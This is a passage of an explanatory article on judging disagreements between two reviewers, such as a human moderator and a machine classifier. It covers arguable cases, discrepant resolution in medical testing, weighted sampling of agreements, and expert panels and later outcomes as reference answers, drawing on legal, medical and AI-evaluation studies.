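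| "Relevant" to "not relevant" | 89% | 3% | 8% |

Only about 5% of the documents were arguable. The first reviewer had made a mistake on nearly all the others, and the senior lawyer had made a mistake on the remainder. The proportions varied a good deal by request. Among documents that a senior lawyer had changed to "relevant", the arguable share was 20% for a request about prepay transactions, a type of commodity deal, and zero for a request about energy schedules.

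Grossman had been the senior lawyer for the request about destroying documents, and Cormack reread a sample of 100 documents she had ruled on. He thought one ruling clearly wrong and nine arguable. She then judged those ten documents again, in random order and without seeing any earlier coding. She repeated her earlier verdict on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable. One reversal, from irrelevant to relevant, was on the document about deleting spare copies of credit approval lists.

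The ten documents suggest that the line between clear and arguable cases is uncertain, since Cormack called nine of them arguable and Grossman agreed about only one of those nine. They can't show how consistent Grossman was overall, because they were chosen for being contested. She had no "arguable" option in 2009, and if someone had asked her to recheck the other 90 rulings, she might have called some of those arguable too.

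The sample also excluded rejected appeals and verdicts that the teams had let stand, and arguable documents might be common in both groups. Even if all 324 rejected appeals were arguable, arguable documents would still make up only about 15% of appeals. The verdicts that nobody appealed are a bigger unknown, because a team might not have bothered to appeal a borderline verdict if it expected to lose. Grossman and Cormack warn against using their figures to estimate reviewers' error rates across the whole collection, since each stage of selection favoured contested documents.

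They also acknowledge that neither of them was independent of the exercise. Grossman had decided appeals in it, and Cormack had taken part in TREC that year. Only one of them reread each document, and the paper describes no blinding except in the recheck of ten documents. However, the result was the opposite of what they had predicted, and they published the documents so that others could check their judgements.

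### Evidence that disagreement is often legitimate

Barnett and Godjevac studied another set of legal documents and reached a different conclusion. A company choosing a document-review supplier had seven teams of lawyers, five from suppliers and two from law firms, sort the same material. The analysis covered 12,130 "families", each an email and any attachments. All seven teams gave the same verdict on only 43% of the families, and the average pair of teams agreed on 75%. The company had planned to use a law firm's verdicts as the standard but decided neither firm's were accurate enough. Barnett and Godjevac see relevance as a matter of degree, which each team turns into a yes or no at a different point.

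The flagging rates partly support this. The strictest team marked 23% of the families relevant and the most generous marked 54%, so the teams could not have been unanimous on more than 69% of families even if they had ranked them identically. Different thresholds alone can't explain the other 26 percentage points of disagreement.

The 43% is also less striking than it sounds, because seven teams can't easily be unanimous. If every family had a definite answer and each team independently got 90% of them right, all seven would agree on only about 48%. The study can't separate ambiguity from error, because it had no reference answer and nobody sorted the disputed families into clear and arguable ones.

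Research on labelling text for AI systems provides better evidence of legitimate disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes annotation errors, which come from carelessness, misunderstood instructions or faulty software, from variation due to real ambiguity or differences in outlook. It cites an analysis of two datasets in which people rated or compared chatbot responses. The annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements purely to error.

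Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators split two to one on 34% of the comments, so a pair of them agreed about 77% of the time on average. When the same annotators judged 96 comments again, weeks or batches later, they repeated their own labels 93% of the time. If random slips caused most of the disagreement, people would contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another. The gap suggests stable differences between the annotators, although someone who consistently misreads the guidelines would produce the same pattern.

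### Which tasks favour which view

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they come from tasks in which "error" means different things. In TREC 2009, a senior lawyer had the authority to define relevance for each request, so a reviewer who departed from that definition was wrong. No one has that authority to decide which of two chatbot responses is more pleasant to read.

Most disagreements are probably errors when the question is about a fact in the item, the written rule covers it, and someone can settle any gaps. Such questions include whether an email mentions shredding or whether a medical trial enrolled children. Legitimate differences are more common when the question concerns taste, offence or degree, when reviewers come from communities with different norms, or when the rule leaves a key word undefined.

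Content moderation falls in between. A platform can decide what counts as a threat under its own rules, and a moderator who ignores that decision is wrong, even if many users would agree with the moderator. But a rule against "credible" threats leaves room for judgement unless it explains what makes a threat credible.

Even subjective tasks have clear cases. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 35 comments giving religious or modesty advice that GPT-5.6 Terra labeled sexist and most annotators did not. All three annotators judged 23 of them not sexist. If the aim is to apply the standards of the commenters' own communities, the model probably got those 23 wrong. On the other 12, one of the three annotators agreed with the model's label, which makes it harder to call an error.

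### How "arguable" can excuse errors

An arguable case counts against nobody, so a team whose system is doing badly has an incentive to find as many as possible. In the running example, the machine raises 294 false alarms on 9,800 harmless posts. If its developers persuaded the investigator to call 100 of those arguable and leave them out, the machine's specificity would rise from 97% to 98% without any change to the machine, and the share of its lone flags that were correct would rise from 11% to 16%.

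*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) examines questions about images that a smaller AI model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong. The researchers sorted the larger model's failures into genuine errors, right answers in the wrong format, and questions that were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key. They instructed the model judges to use the third label only with strong evidence, and not merely because the wrong answer seemed plausible.

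Even so, the coders called questions faulty or ambiguous at different rates. Three of the researchers each coded the same 127 questions and applied the label to between 13% and 20% of them. At least two of the three applied it to 15.7%. GPT-5.4 used the label for only 2.6% of a larger set of 1,300, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 127 were chosen to include extra questions that a model judge had already called faulty or ambiguous. GPT-5.4 was also told which answer was correct and asked why the larger model had failed, which may have made it less likely to question the answer key.

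An investigator should separately record faulty answer keys, ambiguous questions, and disputes that the swap test explained. A faulty key is someone's mistake and can be corrected, but correcting the key won't help if the question is ambiguous.

Anyone who calls a case arguable should have to write down the best argument for each verdict, based on the wording of the rule. This is easy for "Somebody ought to teach him a lesson", but there is no serious argument that "this exam is going to kill me" threatens violence. Ideally the person sorting the cases has no stake in either reviewer's score and doesn't know which verdict came from the machine.

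Calculating the results twice also helps, once without the arguable cases and once with each of them counted against the reviewer being evaluated. If the conclusion changes, it depends on how the cases were sorted, and a second person should repeat the sorting without seeing the first person's labels. The platform can then use the arguable cases to improve its rules. Once it has decided whether "Somebody ought to teach him a lesson" counts as a threat and has given both reviewers the rule, a verdict that contradicts the rule on a later post of this kind is an error.

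## Choosing which cases to review again

After running the swap test and sorting the arguable cases, the investigator chooses which posts to send to an adjudicator. The disputed posts are the obvious choice. Suppose all 387 disputes in the running example are real and none is arguable. Then exactly one reviewer is wrong in each dispute, whereas both reviewers are wrong in only three of the 9,613 agreements (one false alarm and two misses). An adjudicator would have to read about 3,200 agreements, on average, to find each shared mistake.

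But the investigator can't know in advance that there are only three. When both reviewers miss a threat, it is counted among the thousands of harmless posts that both cleared, and it can't be identified from the four counts. Reviewing only the disputes gives exact answers to some questions but badly wrong answers to others.

### What the disagreements show

We assume for now that the adjudicator is always right (a later section corrects for mistakes). On the disputed posts, the person was right 301 times and the machine 86 times. The difference of 215 is 2.15% of the 10,000 posts, so the person's overall accuracy is exactly 2.15 percentage points higher than the machine's. Posts on which the two agree don't affect this gap, because either both are right or both are wrong.

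*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) traces this idea to McNemar's work in 1947 and uses it to check whether an updated model is worse than the one it replaces. The difference in accuracy cannot exceed the share of items on which the two disagree, so the investigator knows before reviewing anything that it is at most 3.87 points. Reviewing a random sample of the disputes may also be enough. If the investigator reviewed 100 of the 387, the estimated gap would usually fall within about half a point of 2.15. In Balachandran's experiments, audits that needed labels used a median of 327 when they drew only on disagreements and 2,906 when they drew on all items.

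The disputes also show that the machine has the higher sensitivity, because it caught 38 threats that the person missed, while the person caught 8 that the machine missed. This holds whatever the posts they agreed on contain. If the adjudicator also reviews the 153 posts that both flagged and finds 152 threats, the totals are 190 for the machine and 160 for the person, so the machine catches 19% more threats, however many both missed. A platform that only wants this comparison can stop after 540 reviews.

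According to the FDA, adjudicating the cases where two tests disagree can show which test is right more often but not how much more. Adjudication does show the difference between their numbers of mistakes, but not the ratio. In the agency's 220-patient example, the tests disagree on nine patients and the new test is right about eight of them, so the old test makes seven more mistakes. If the tests had no mistakes in common, the old test would have made eight mistakes and the new test one, a ratio of eight to one. But both tests are wrong about another seven patients, so the totals are 15 and 8, and the old test makes less than twice as many mistakes as the new one. The seven-patient difference holds only for those 220 patients, since a different mix of sick and healthy people would change it.

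For some other measures, reviewing only the disputed cases isn't even enough to show which reviewer is better. One is the *F1 score*, which combines sensitivity with the share of a reviewer's flags that are correct. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items, of which four deserve a flag. Classifier A flags three items that classifier B clears, and only one of the three deserves it. Both flag another three items and clear the remaining four. B is more accurate than A by one item, but the other three items that deserve a flag could be anywhere among the agreements. A has the higher F1 score (0.2 to 0) if both classifiers missed all three, but B does (0.86 to 0.8) if both caught them. When the researchers compared pairs of real classifiers, they found that even with every disagreement correctly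 labelled, either classifier could still have been ahead by at least 0.01 in about a fifth of the comparisons on average.

Measures that use a classifier's confidence depend even more on cases where the classifiers agree, because two classifiers can give the same verdict with different confidence. Across the 108 comparisons in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026), labels for the disagreements settled every choice based on accuracy but none based on a measure that accounts for how confident a classifier is in its mistakes.

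### What the disagreements hide

Neither reviewer's error rate can be worked out from the disputes. Suppose both reviewers missed the same 30 threats instead of the same 2, perhaps because neither recognises a new slang term. The four counts and the adjudicator's rulings on the 387 disputes would stay the same.

Under discrepant resolution, all 153 posts that both reviewers flagged count as threats, and all 9,460 that both cleared count as harmless. Adding the disputed posts judged to be threats, 38 flagged only by the machine and 8 only by the human, gives a total of 199. The machine flagged 191 of these, or 96%. There are actually 228 threats, and the machine flagged 190 of them, or 83%.

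| | Reviewing only disputes | Truth with 2 shared misses | Truth with 30 shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 199 | 200 | 228 |
| Machine's sensitivity | 96% | 95% | 83% |
| Person's sensitivity | 81% | 80% | 70% |
| Machine's specificity | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Person's specificity | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy gap | 2.15 points | 2.15 points | 2.15 points |

Specificity hardly changes, because 30 posts are few compared with the roughly 9,800 harmless ones, but they are many compared with 200 threats. The method therefore does the most damage when reviewers are looking for something rare.

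Discrepant resolution also assumes that the two reviewers together catch everything. A platform that relied on it would conclude that the machine and the moderator never missed the same threat, even with 30 shared misses, which make up 13% of all threats.

### The debate over discrepant resolution in medical testing

Laboratories had a good reason to adopt the method. For decades they diagnosed chlamydia, a common sexually transmitted infection, by growing the bacteria in a cell culture. Culture almost never gives a false alarm but misses some infections. When more sensitive tests based on DNA arrived, many of their apparent false alarms were infections that culture had missed. Judging a better test by a worse one can greatly understate its accuracy. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a hypothetical test whose true sensitivity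 of 98% would appear to be 67.1%. Using a third test on the samples where the first two disagreed looked like a cheap way to correct this.

Discrepant resolution had been in use since at least 1984, but according to *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998), nobody raised concerns about it until 1996. Alula Hadgu and other critics then showed that the method makes a new test look more accurate than it is, even when the third test is perfect. They also objected to it in principle, because the new test's result helps decide which patients get a third test and so influences the standard the new test is judged against.

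Alonzo and Pepe use a study of 324 specimens from clinics in China and Taiwan to illustrate the problem. A new antibody-based test and culture were both positive on 20 specimens and both negative on 294. The new test alone was positive on 7, and culture alone on 3. Compared with culture, the new test's sensitivity was 20 out of 23, or 87%. The third test, a DNA test, was positive on 4 of the 7 specimens that were positive only on the new test and 2 of the 3 that were positive only on culture. Discrepant resolution therefore gave a sensitivity of 24 out of 26, or 92%.

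The DNA test was also run on the 294 specimens that both other tests called negative, and it was positive on two. Counting those two as infections lowers the new test's sensitivity to 24 out of 28, or 86%. Alonzo and Pepe preferred to call a specimen infected if either culture or the DNA test was positive. This adds back one specimen that was positive only on culture, and lowers sensitivity to 24 out of 29, or 83%. They calculated that if the DNA test had been positive on 9 of the 294 instead of 2, sensitivity would have been 67%. Specificity would have stayed at about 98% even if half of the 294 had been positive.

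Some researchers defended discrepant resolution as the less flawed of two imperfect methods. Alonzo and Pepe report that *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (1998), by Green, Black and Johnson, found it reasonably good at estimating specificity but not sensitivity, and in some situations less biased than using culture alone. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that neither method is always better, and the running example supports them. Taking the moderator's verdicts as the truth puts the machine's sensitivity at 73%, while discrepant resolution puts it at 96%. With 2 shared misses, the true sensitivity is 95%, so discrepant resolution is much closer. With 30, it is 83%, and the 73% estimate is slightly closer. An investigator who has not reviewed any agreements can't tell which situation applies.

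The FDA advised against the method in its 2007 guidance, which followed a 1998 expert meeting and a 2003 draft. It objects particularly to revising the original table so that every disagreement resolved in the new test's favor is counted as an agreement. In the 220-patient example, this raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. Sensitivity calculated from the revised table would be 98%, when the true figure is 86%. Revision can never lower agreement, and the agency points out that even replacing the third test with a coin flip would raise it.

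According to the FDA, unbiased estimates of sensitivity and specificity require a third test that is a reference standard, applied to the disputed specimens and at least some of those on which the first two tests agreed. Repeating one of the original tests on the disputed specimens does not meet this requirement. The agency still allows laboratories to investigate disagreements, provided they report the results separately and leave the original table unchanged. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a kit for detecting joint infections, for example, researchers retested disputed specimens but did not use the results to recalculate the kit's performance. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that discrepant resolution is typically not recommended, and *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* gives it as an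 example of how bias gets into a study.

### The same shortcut in AI evaluation

AI researchers often use discrepant resolution without calling it that. A team rechecks the items where a model disagrees with a dataset's human labels and finds that some of the labels were wrong. The team may then be tempted to credit the model for those items.

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* rechecked disagreements between human annotators and two models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. The models had sorted 200 statements into arguments for the minimum wage, arguments against it and non-arguments, with apparent accuracies of 84.5% and 82.5%. The recheck found that the annotators were wrong and the model was right in 13 of GPT-4o's disagreements and 10 of o3-mini's. Both the annotators and the model were wrong in one other disagreement for GPT-4o and four others for o3-mini.

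Counting the models as correct where the annotators were mistaken would raise the models' accuracies to 91% and 87.5%. The researchers called that conclusion premature because they had not checked the cases where the models and annotators agreed. They suspected that shared mistakes were very rare, since statements on which people and models agree are probably easier, but they declined to estimate how often such mistakes occur.

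GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 169 statements. If both were wrong on 13 of those, or 8%, the improvement would disappear and GPT-4o's accuracy would be back at 84.5%. The researchers could have rechecked a random 50 of the 169 with about the same effort as they spent rechecking the 46 disputed statements. Finding no mistakes would have made it unlikely that the 169 contained more than about 10, which would put GPT-4o's accuracy at 86% or more and show that at least some of the improvement was real.

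*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) uses a similar shortcut on datasets for detecting hallucinations (statements that a model has made up). It sent two human adjudicators only items on which the original label, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all agree, up to 100 items. The adjudicators' decisions then became part of the reference answers used to score the models. An item that the original annotator and both models got wrong would keep its wrong label, and both models would get credit for it.

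*DyMT-ESB* (2026), which tests chatbots for social bias, is more careful. Its annotators went back to the items on which they had disagreed with a model judge, read the judge's reasons and often found its label acceptable. The paper uses this result only to describe the ambiguous cases and warns against treating it as an independent measure of agreement.

### Adding agreements to the sample

The FDA suggests reviewing all of the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. Each cell of the table then has its own sampling rate, which the calculation has to account for. If the adjudicator reviews one in ten of the posts in a cell, every threat found there counts as ten. This multiplier, the number of posts in the cell divided by the number reviewed, is the *weight*.

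Suppose that the two reviewers really did share 30 misses. The investigator sends the adjudicator all 387 disputes, a random 51 of the 153 posts that both flagged and a random 1,000 of the 9,460 that both cleared. On average, such a sample would include about three of the 30 shared misses. A typical result might be:

| Machine | Person | Posts | Reviewed | Weight | Threats found | Estimated threats |
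|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 153 | 51 | 3 | 51 | 153 |
| yes | no | 331 | 331 | 1 | 38 | 38 |
| no | yes | 56 | 56 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| no | no | 9,460 | 1,000 | 9.46 | 3 | 28 |
| **Total** | | **10,000** | **1,438** | | **100** | **227** |

The machine flagged an estimated 153 + 38 = 191 of the 227 threats, a sensitivity of 84%. The person flagged 161, or 71%. Both estimates are within one percentage point of the true values.

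Leaving out the weights would change the estimates considerably. The adjudicator found 100 threats, of which the machine had flagged 89 and the person 59, so their sensitivities would appear to be 89% and 59%. The machine's specificity would appear to be 78% instead of 97%, because the sample includes every harmless post that the machine alone flagged but only about a tenth of those that both reviewers cleared.

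Hawkins and colleagues derived standard errors for this kind of design, which doesn't require the two reviewers' errors to be independent. In their invented example, a new test and an imperfect older one give results on 3,000 specimens. A perfect test then checks 200 specimens from each of the four cells. The new test's sensitivity appears to be 90% if the older test is treated as correct, but the weighted estimate is 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. They calculated that a simple random sample would have needed about 1,450 perfect tests, rather than 800, to be as precise.

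The same saving is unlikely when the thing being looked for is rare. In that example, about two thirds of the specimens had the condition, and only 400 of the 3,000 were negative on both tests. With the moderation posts, a simple random sample of 1,438 would measure the machine's sensitivity about as precisely as the design above, because it would include even more of the posts that both reviewers cleared. But it would contain only about 56 of the 387 disputes. The main reason to review all of the disputes is to learn why they happened, so that someone can fix the machine or retrain the moderators.

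The agreements should be drawn at random and in advance. If the investigator picks ones that look suspicious, nobody can work out how to weight them. Mixing the agreements in with the disputes also helps, since an adjudicator who knows that both reviewers cleared a post may not read it carefully.

### How many agreements to review

Even if a sample of agreements contains no mistakes, there may be mistakes among the rest. By the *rule of three*, if a random sample of *n* items contains no mistakes, one can be 95% confident that the overall rate of mistakes is below about 3/*n*. For a sample of 1,000, that limit is 0.3%. Since 0.3% of 9,460 posts is about 28, both reviewers could still have missed about 28 of the same threats, and the machine's sensitivity could be anywhere from 84% to 96%.

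| Clean draws from the 9,460 posts that both cleared | Shared misses that could remain | Lowest plausible sensitivity of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 84% |
| 3,000 | 9 | 92% |

These limits are slightly pessimistic, because the rule ignores that the reviewed posts are no longer in doubt. An exact calculation for 1,000 draws gives 26 instead of 28. The difference is larger when the sample covers much of the cell.

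To choose a sample size, the investigator can start with the decision that depends on the result. Suppose the platform will keep the machine only if it catches at least 90% of threats. The adjudicator has confirmed 190 threats that the machine caught and 8 that it missed, so the machine can meet that threshold with up to about 13 shared misses. To rule out more than 13, the investigator needs 3 × 9,460 / 13, or about 2,200, draws with no shared misses. If the sample might turn up one shared miss, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the sample grows to about 3,450 draws. If it might turn up two, the 3 becomes 6.3 and the sample grows to about 4,600.

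It makes sense to plan for at least one shared miss in the sample. Even if the whole cell contains only two, a sample of 2,200 has about a 40% chance of including one. The investigator should also fix the sample size beforehand, because someone who keeps drawing until the result looks good enough will be overconfident in it. Some methods allow repeated checks, such as Balachandran's for comparing two models.

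Finding a few mistakes doesn't make the estimate precise either. The three shared misses in the sample of 1,000 gave an estimate of 28, but the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 83, so the machine's sensitivity could be as high as 93% or as low as 68%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the largest cell, where each threat the adjudicator finds adds more than nine to the estimated total, compared with three in the cell of posts that both reviewers flagged. Sampling in the largest cell gives the estimated number of threats a standard error of about 16, while sampling in the cell that both flagged gives one of between 1 and 2. Reviewing all 153 posts that both flagged would take little work, but it would hardly improve the estimate of sensitivity.

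If the only aim were to measure the machine's sensitivity, the usual formula for dividing up a sample would assign roughly nine in ten repeat reviews to cases that both reviewers cleared. Alonzo and Pepe found, however, that the precision of a specificity estimate depends mainly on how many of the cases flagged only by the new test receive the third test. Someone who cares only about false alarms can therefore review few of the cases that both reviewers cleared.

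Splitting the largest cell by the machine's score can give a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews. Most classifiers produce a score, and shared misses may be concentrated among the posts that scored just below the machine's cut-off. Suppose 460 such posts contain 24 of the 30 shared misses, and the other 9,000 contain 6. Reviewing all 460 and a random 540 of the rest would take the same 1,000 reviews but reduce the standard error from about 16 threats to about 10. The investigator still needs to review some low-scoring posts, because a machine that doesn't recognise a slang term will give threats that use it very low scores.

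Having few threats can also limit precision. The chlamydia study had only 29 infections, so its estimate of sensitivity was going to be imprecise even if all 294 joint negatives went to the DNA test. Sending only half of them would have increased the standard error by just 15%.

### Cases selected because machines got them wrong

Investigators sometimes choose cases where several machines disagreed with the human label. This works well for finding human mistakes but gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

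ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers on the 50,000 images in its validation set, which other researchers had relabelled. All 66 disagreed with the original label on 1,892 images. The relabelling produced a decision on 1,833 of these, and 61% of those had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could have correctly named a different one.

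The share of wrong labels was higher among images that more classifiers failed. Among images that a single typical model failed, 28% of the labels were wrong. Each time requiring more classifiers to fail halved the number of remaining images, that share rose by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5. Someone who reviewed only the images that all 66 classifiers failed might conclude that most of ImageNet's labels were wrong. Audits of coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench could overstate the error rate in the same way when they start from the problems that models fail.

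The 1,892 images also contain only about a fifth of all the wrong labels in the set. For each of the other wrong labels, at least one classifier gave the same wrong answer. A typical classifier repeated the mistake on 47% of the wrongly labelled images. Reviewing only its disagreements with the labels would therefore miss these human errors and count them as correct answers by the classifier. Many of these classifiers were trained on ImageNet's training labels, which probably made them more likely to repeat such mistakes than a separately developed machine.

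The percentages depend on who decides what is in the picture. In a different relabelling, 69% of the images that every classifier failed had wrong labels, compared with 15.7% of all images. The two relabellings differed on whether the original label was right for 14% of images. A classifier's failure doesn't always mean the label is wrong, either. When Guo imitated the selection rule behind ImageNet-A, a set of difficult images, only 24% of the selected images had wrong labels, although the trend from the other tests predicted 60%. That rule lets the classifier choose among only 200 of the 1,000 possible labels. In the published version of ImageNet-A, which people had also checked by hand, about 10% of a small sample had wrong labels, roughly the same as in ImageNet.

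Guo's analysis of ImageNet-Hard, another difficult set, shows how much it matters to recheck successes as well as errors. About half of the set comes from ImageNet, and 32% of those images had no correct label among the accepted answers. Guo first added correct labels while still accepting the original ones, so the corrections could only raise a model's score. The best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Guo then accepted only labels for objects that were in the picture and left out images that showed none of ImageNet's categories. On the remaining images, the model gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost it for 13% of its former successes, so its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

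## Deciding who was right in each case

The investigator sends the chosen posts to an adjudicator. The calculations so far assumed that the adjudicator is always right, but real adjudicators make mistakes. Someone who only reads the same post under the same rule is a third reviewer and may repeat the mistakes of the first two. A good adjudicator has something the reviewers lacked, such as more evidence, more time or the authority to say what the rule means.

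How an organisation settles disputes may also change its overall results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, compares six studies of AI in breast screening. The share of women called back was about a fifth lower with AI in two of the studies and 13% higher in another. The review suggests that the difference depends on the model's threshold and on how each programme settled disagreements, not on the algorithm, but the programmes also differed in many other ways.

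### Sources of a reference answer

| Source | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A test that someone can run | Building the test | It checks something other than the rule |
| A later outcome | Months or years of waiting | The outcome depends on the verdict, or nobody could have foreseen it |
| A documentary source | Minutes or hours of searching per item | The source is silent, out of date or open to interpretation |
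| An expert panel | Several experts' time per item | Members share a blind spot or defer to one another |
| One senior expert | One expert's time per item | Nobody notices the expert's own inconsistencies |
| A stronger model | Often only cents per item | It shares the first machine's mistakes or instructions |

When a test exists, it is the best way to decide who was right. Measuring Grossman and Cormack's letter Ts with a ruler settles which are taller than they are wide, and running a program shows whether it crashes on a given input. But a test checks only what its designer meant it to check, so a program can pass every test and still do something the customer didn't want.

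Later outcomes are a poor guide for the moderation posts, because a threat breaks the rule whether or not its author acts on it. Documents help with some posts. If a moderator cleared "I will find you" as a line from a film, the adjudicator can look up the script. The script shows where the words came from, but people can still use a quotation to threaten someone.

A senior expert is a sensible choice when one person has authority over the rule, as the senior lawyers did in TREC 2009. The main risk is that the expert is inconsistent, which can be detected only if the expert judges some items twice, as Grossman did.

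### Later outcomes

Breast screening is one of the few fields in which later diagnoses reveal many of the right answers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* covers 115,973 women screened by five UK services in 2015–2016. Radiologists found 876 cancers at that screening. Another 336 were diagnosed before the next appointment and 789 at the next screening, which in the UK is normally three years later. An investigator who stopped after the first round would have known about fewer than half of the 2,001 cancers.

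Once outcomes are known, researchers can tell who missed what. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial AI model on 1,829 mammograms that radiologists had read for earlier studies. They examined 26 confirmed cancers on which the model and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The model had missed 15, and at least one radiologist had missed the other 11. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers the model missed and 21 mm for those the radiologists missed, so the two seem to have different weaknesses. A cancer counted as missed by radiologists if even one had cleared it, even when others had spotted it, so the counts are not miss rates. All 26 women had cancer, so these cases also can't be used to compare false alarms.

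The same cases suggest how well a panel would have done as the arbiter. Fourteen radiologists reread the images and rated the cancer "very likely" malignant in only 91 of 364 ratings (25%). They would have recalled some of the other women on weaker suspicion. However, their agreement was below 0.40 on every feature they assessed, so a different panel might well have reached different verdicts.

A later cancer doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, as the Bergen case showed. Moshina and colleagues reviewed 46 cancers that had appeared between screenings. The panel classed 8 as missed and another 10 as showing small but significant signs. In 9 the signs were too vague to point to cancer, and the panel considered the other 19 correctly cleared. Since the panel knew where to look, the number of genuine misses may be lower.

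A machine can also be right by luck. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, pairs of human arbitrators overruled an AI model's recall of 93 women who did have cancer. The original screening had caught 13 of these cancers, while 28 were found before the next screening and 52 at the next screening. Judged by outcome alone, the model was right in all 93 cases. But in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the cancer's true site, the model had marked the wrong place. The arbitrators had reason to reject those marks on healthy tissue, even though the women had cancer elsewhere.

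The worst case is an outcome that depends on the verdict in dispute. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists met to discuss mammograms that either a colleague or the software had flagged. The study counted a woman as negative if doctors found no cancer or if the meeting recommended no further tests. That definition works for counting the cancers that a programme finds, but investigators can't use it to judge whether the meeting was right to dismiss a flag, because it counts every dismissal as correct. They can avoid this problem only by following up the people whom the reviewers cleared as well as those they flagged.

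### Panels and votes

If no test or outcome can show who was right, several experts can vote on the case or discuss it. The voting rule matters a great deal when what they are looking for is rare. Suppose three moderators, each as accurate as the one in the running example and with independent errors, judge all 10,000 posts. If a post counts as a threat when at least two moderators say it is, they miss about 21 of the 200 threats and raise about one false alarm. If one "yes" is enough, they miss only about two threats but raise about 146 false alarms.

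Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, compared voting with discussion. Two separate panels of three radiologists read about 1,100 chest X-rays for six kinds of abnormality. Each radiologist first read the image alone. The panel then discussed any disagreement anonymously in writing, and 88% of disagreements were settled within two rounds. The researchers measured how well the two panels agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha:

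| Finding | Two individuals | Majority vote | Any reader says yes | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Discussion did clearly better than a majority vote for fractures and fluid, and about the same or slightly worse for the rest. Radiologists can easily overlook a fracture, but it is hard to deny once a colleague points to it. The panel whose decisions the researchers traced ended up marking every disputed fracture as present. Marking a fracture as present whenever any reader said "yes" worked equally well and required no discussion. That rule did badly for cloudy areas, where the radiologists could all see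 something but disagreed about what to call it.

Discussion can also persuade a panel to adopt a minority view that is right. On one X-ray, two of the three radiologists judged the heart normal until the third measured its width against the chest and changed their minds. But the study measured only whether a second panel would reach the same answer, not whether the answer was correct. On one image, both panels discussed a possible collapsed lung and reached opposite conclusions.

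Many disputes remain unresolved after discussion. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, recruited 36 sleep technologists and divided them into panels of three. Each panel classified 30-second windows of one patient's night of sleep into five stages. Panel members disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows. After three rounds in which each member reviewed the disputes and gave reasons, 1,667 disputes (37%) remained. The panels had more trouble than Duggan's radiologists, perhaps because sleep stages have no sharp boundaries and there were five to choose from.

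Each of the three technologists received $112.50 for about three hours' work, so reviewing one night of sleep took about nine hours of expert time and cost $337.50. For the moderation sample of 1,438 posts, three moderators spending a minute each on every post would need about 72 hours in total before any discussion. Discussion takes less time if all three judge separately and discuss only the posts on which they differ. This misses any mistake that all three make, and such mistakes are most likely when they have the same training as the moderator whose verdict is in dispute.

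### Experts and fact-checkers

Adjudicators who rely on expertise can reach different answers from those who rely on documents. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. They divided the answers into short sections, which human annotators and GPT-5 checked for errors. They then sent 834 sections to medical experts, who relied on their training, and to fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence.

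The experts and fact-checkers agreed on 73% of the sections, but they would have agreed on about two thirds by chance, because both groups found errors in most sections (about 84% and 76%). On a kappa-like scale, which corrects for chance, their agreement was only 0.18. In about two thirds of their disagreements, the expert saw an error and the fact-checker didn't. Experts may know things that are hard to find in print, or the annotators' comments may have swayed them more. Two experts disagreed with each other on 19% of sections, and two fact-checkers on 33%.

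The choice of adjudicator changed the reviewers' scores. GPT-5 caught 80% of the errors when fact-checkers settled the reference answers, but 71% when experts did. The human annotators' flags were correct 75% of the time with fact-checkers and 87% with experts. An investigator could report both sets of figures, or decide beforehand whether "error" means a conflict with published sources or with clinical judgement.

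### A stronger model as adjudicator

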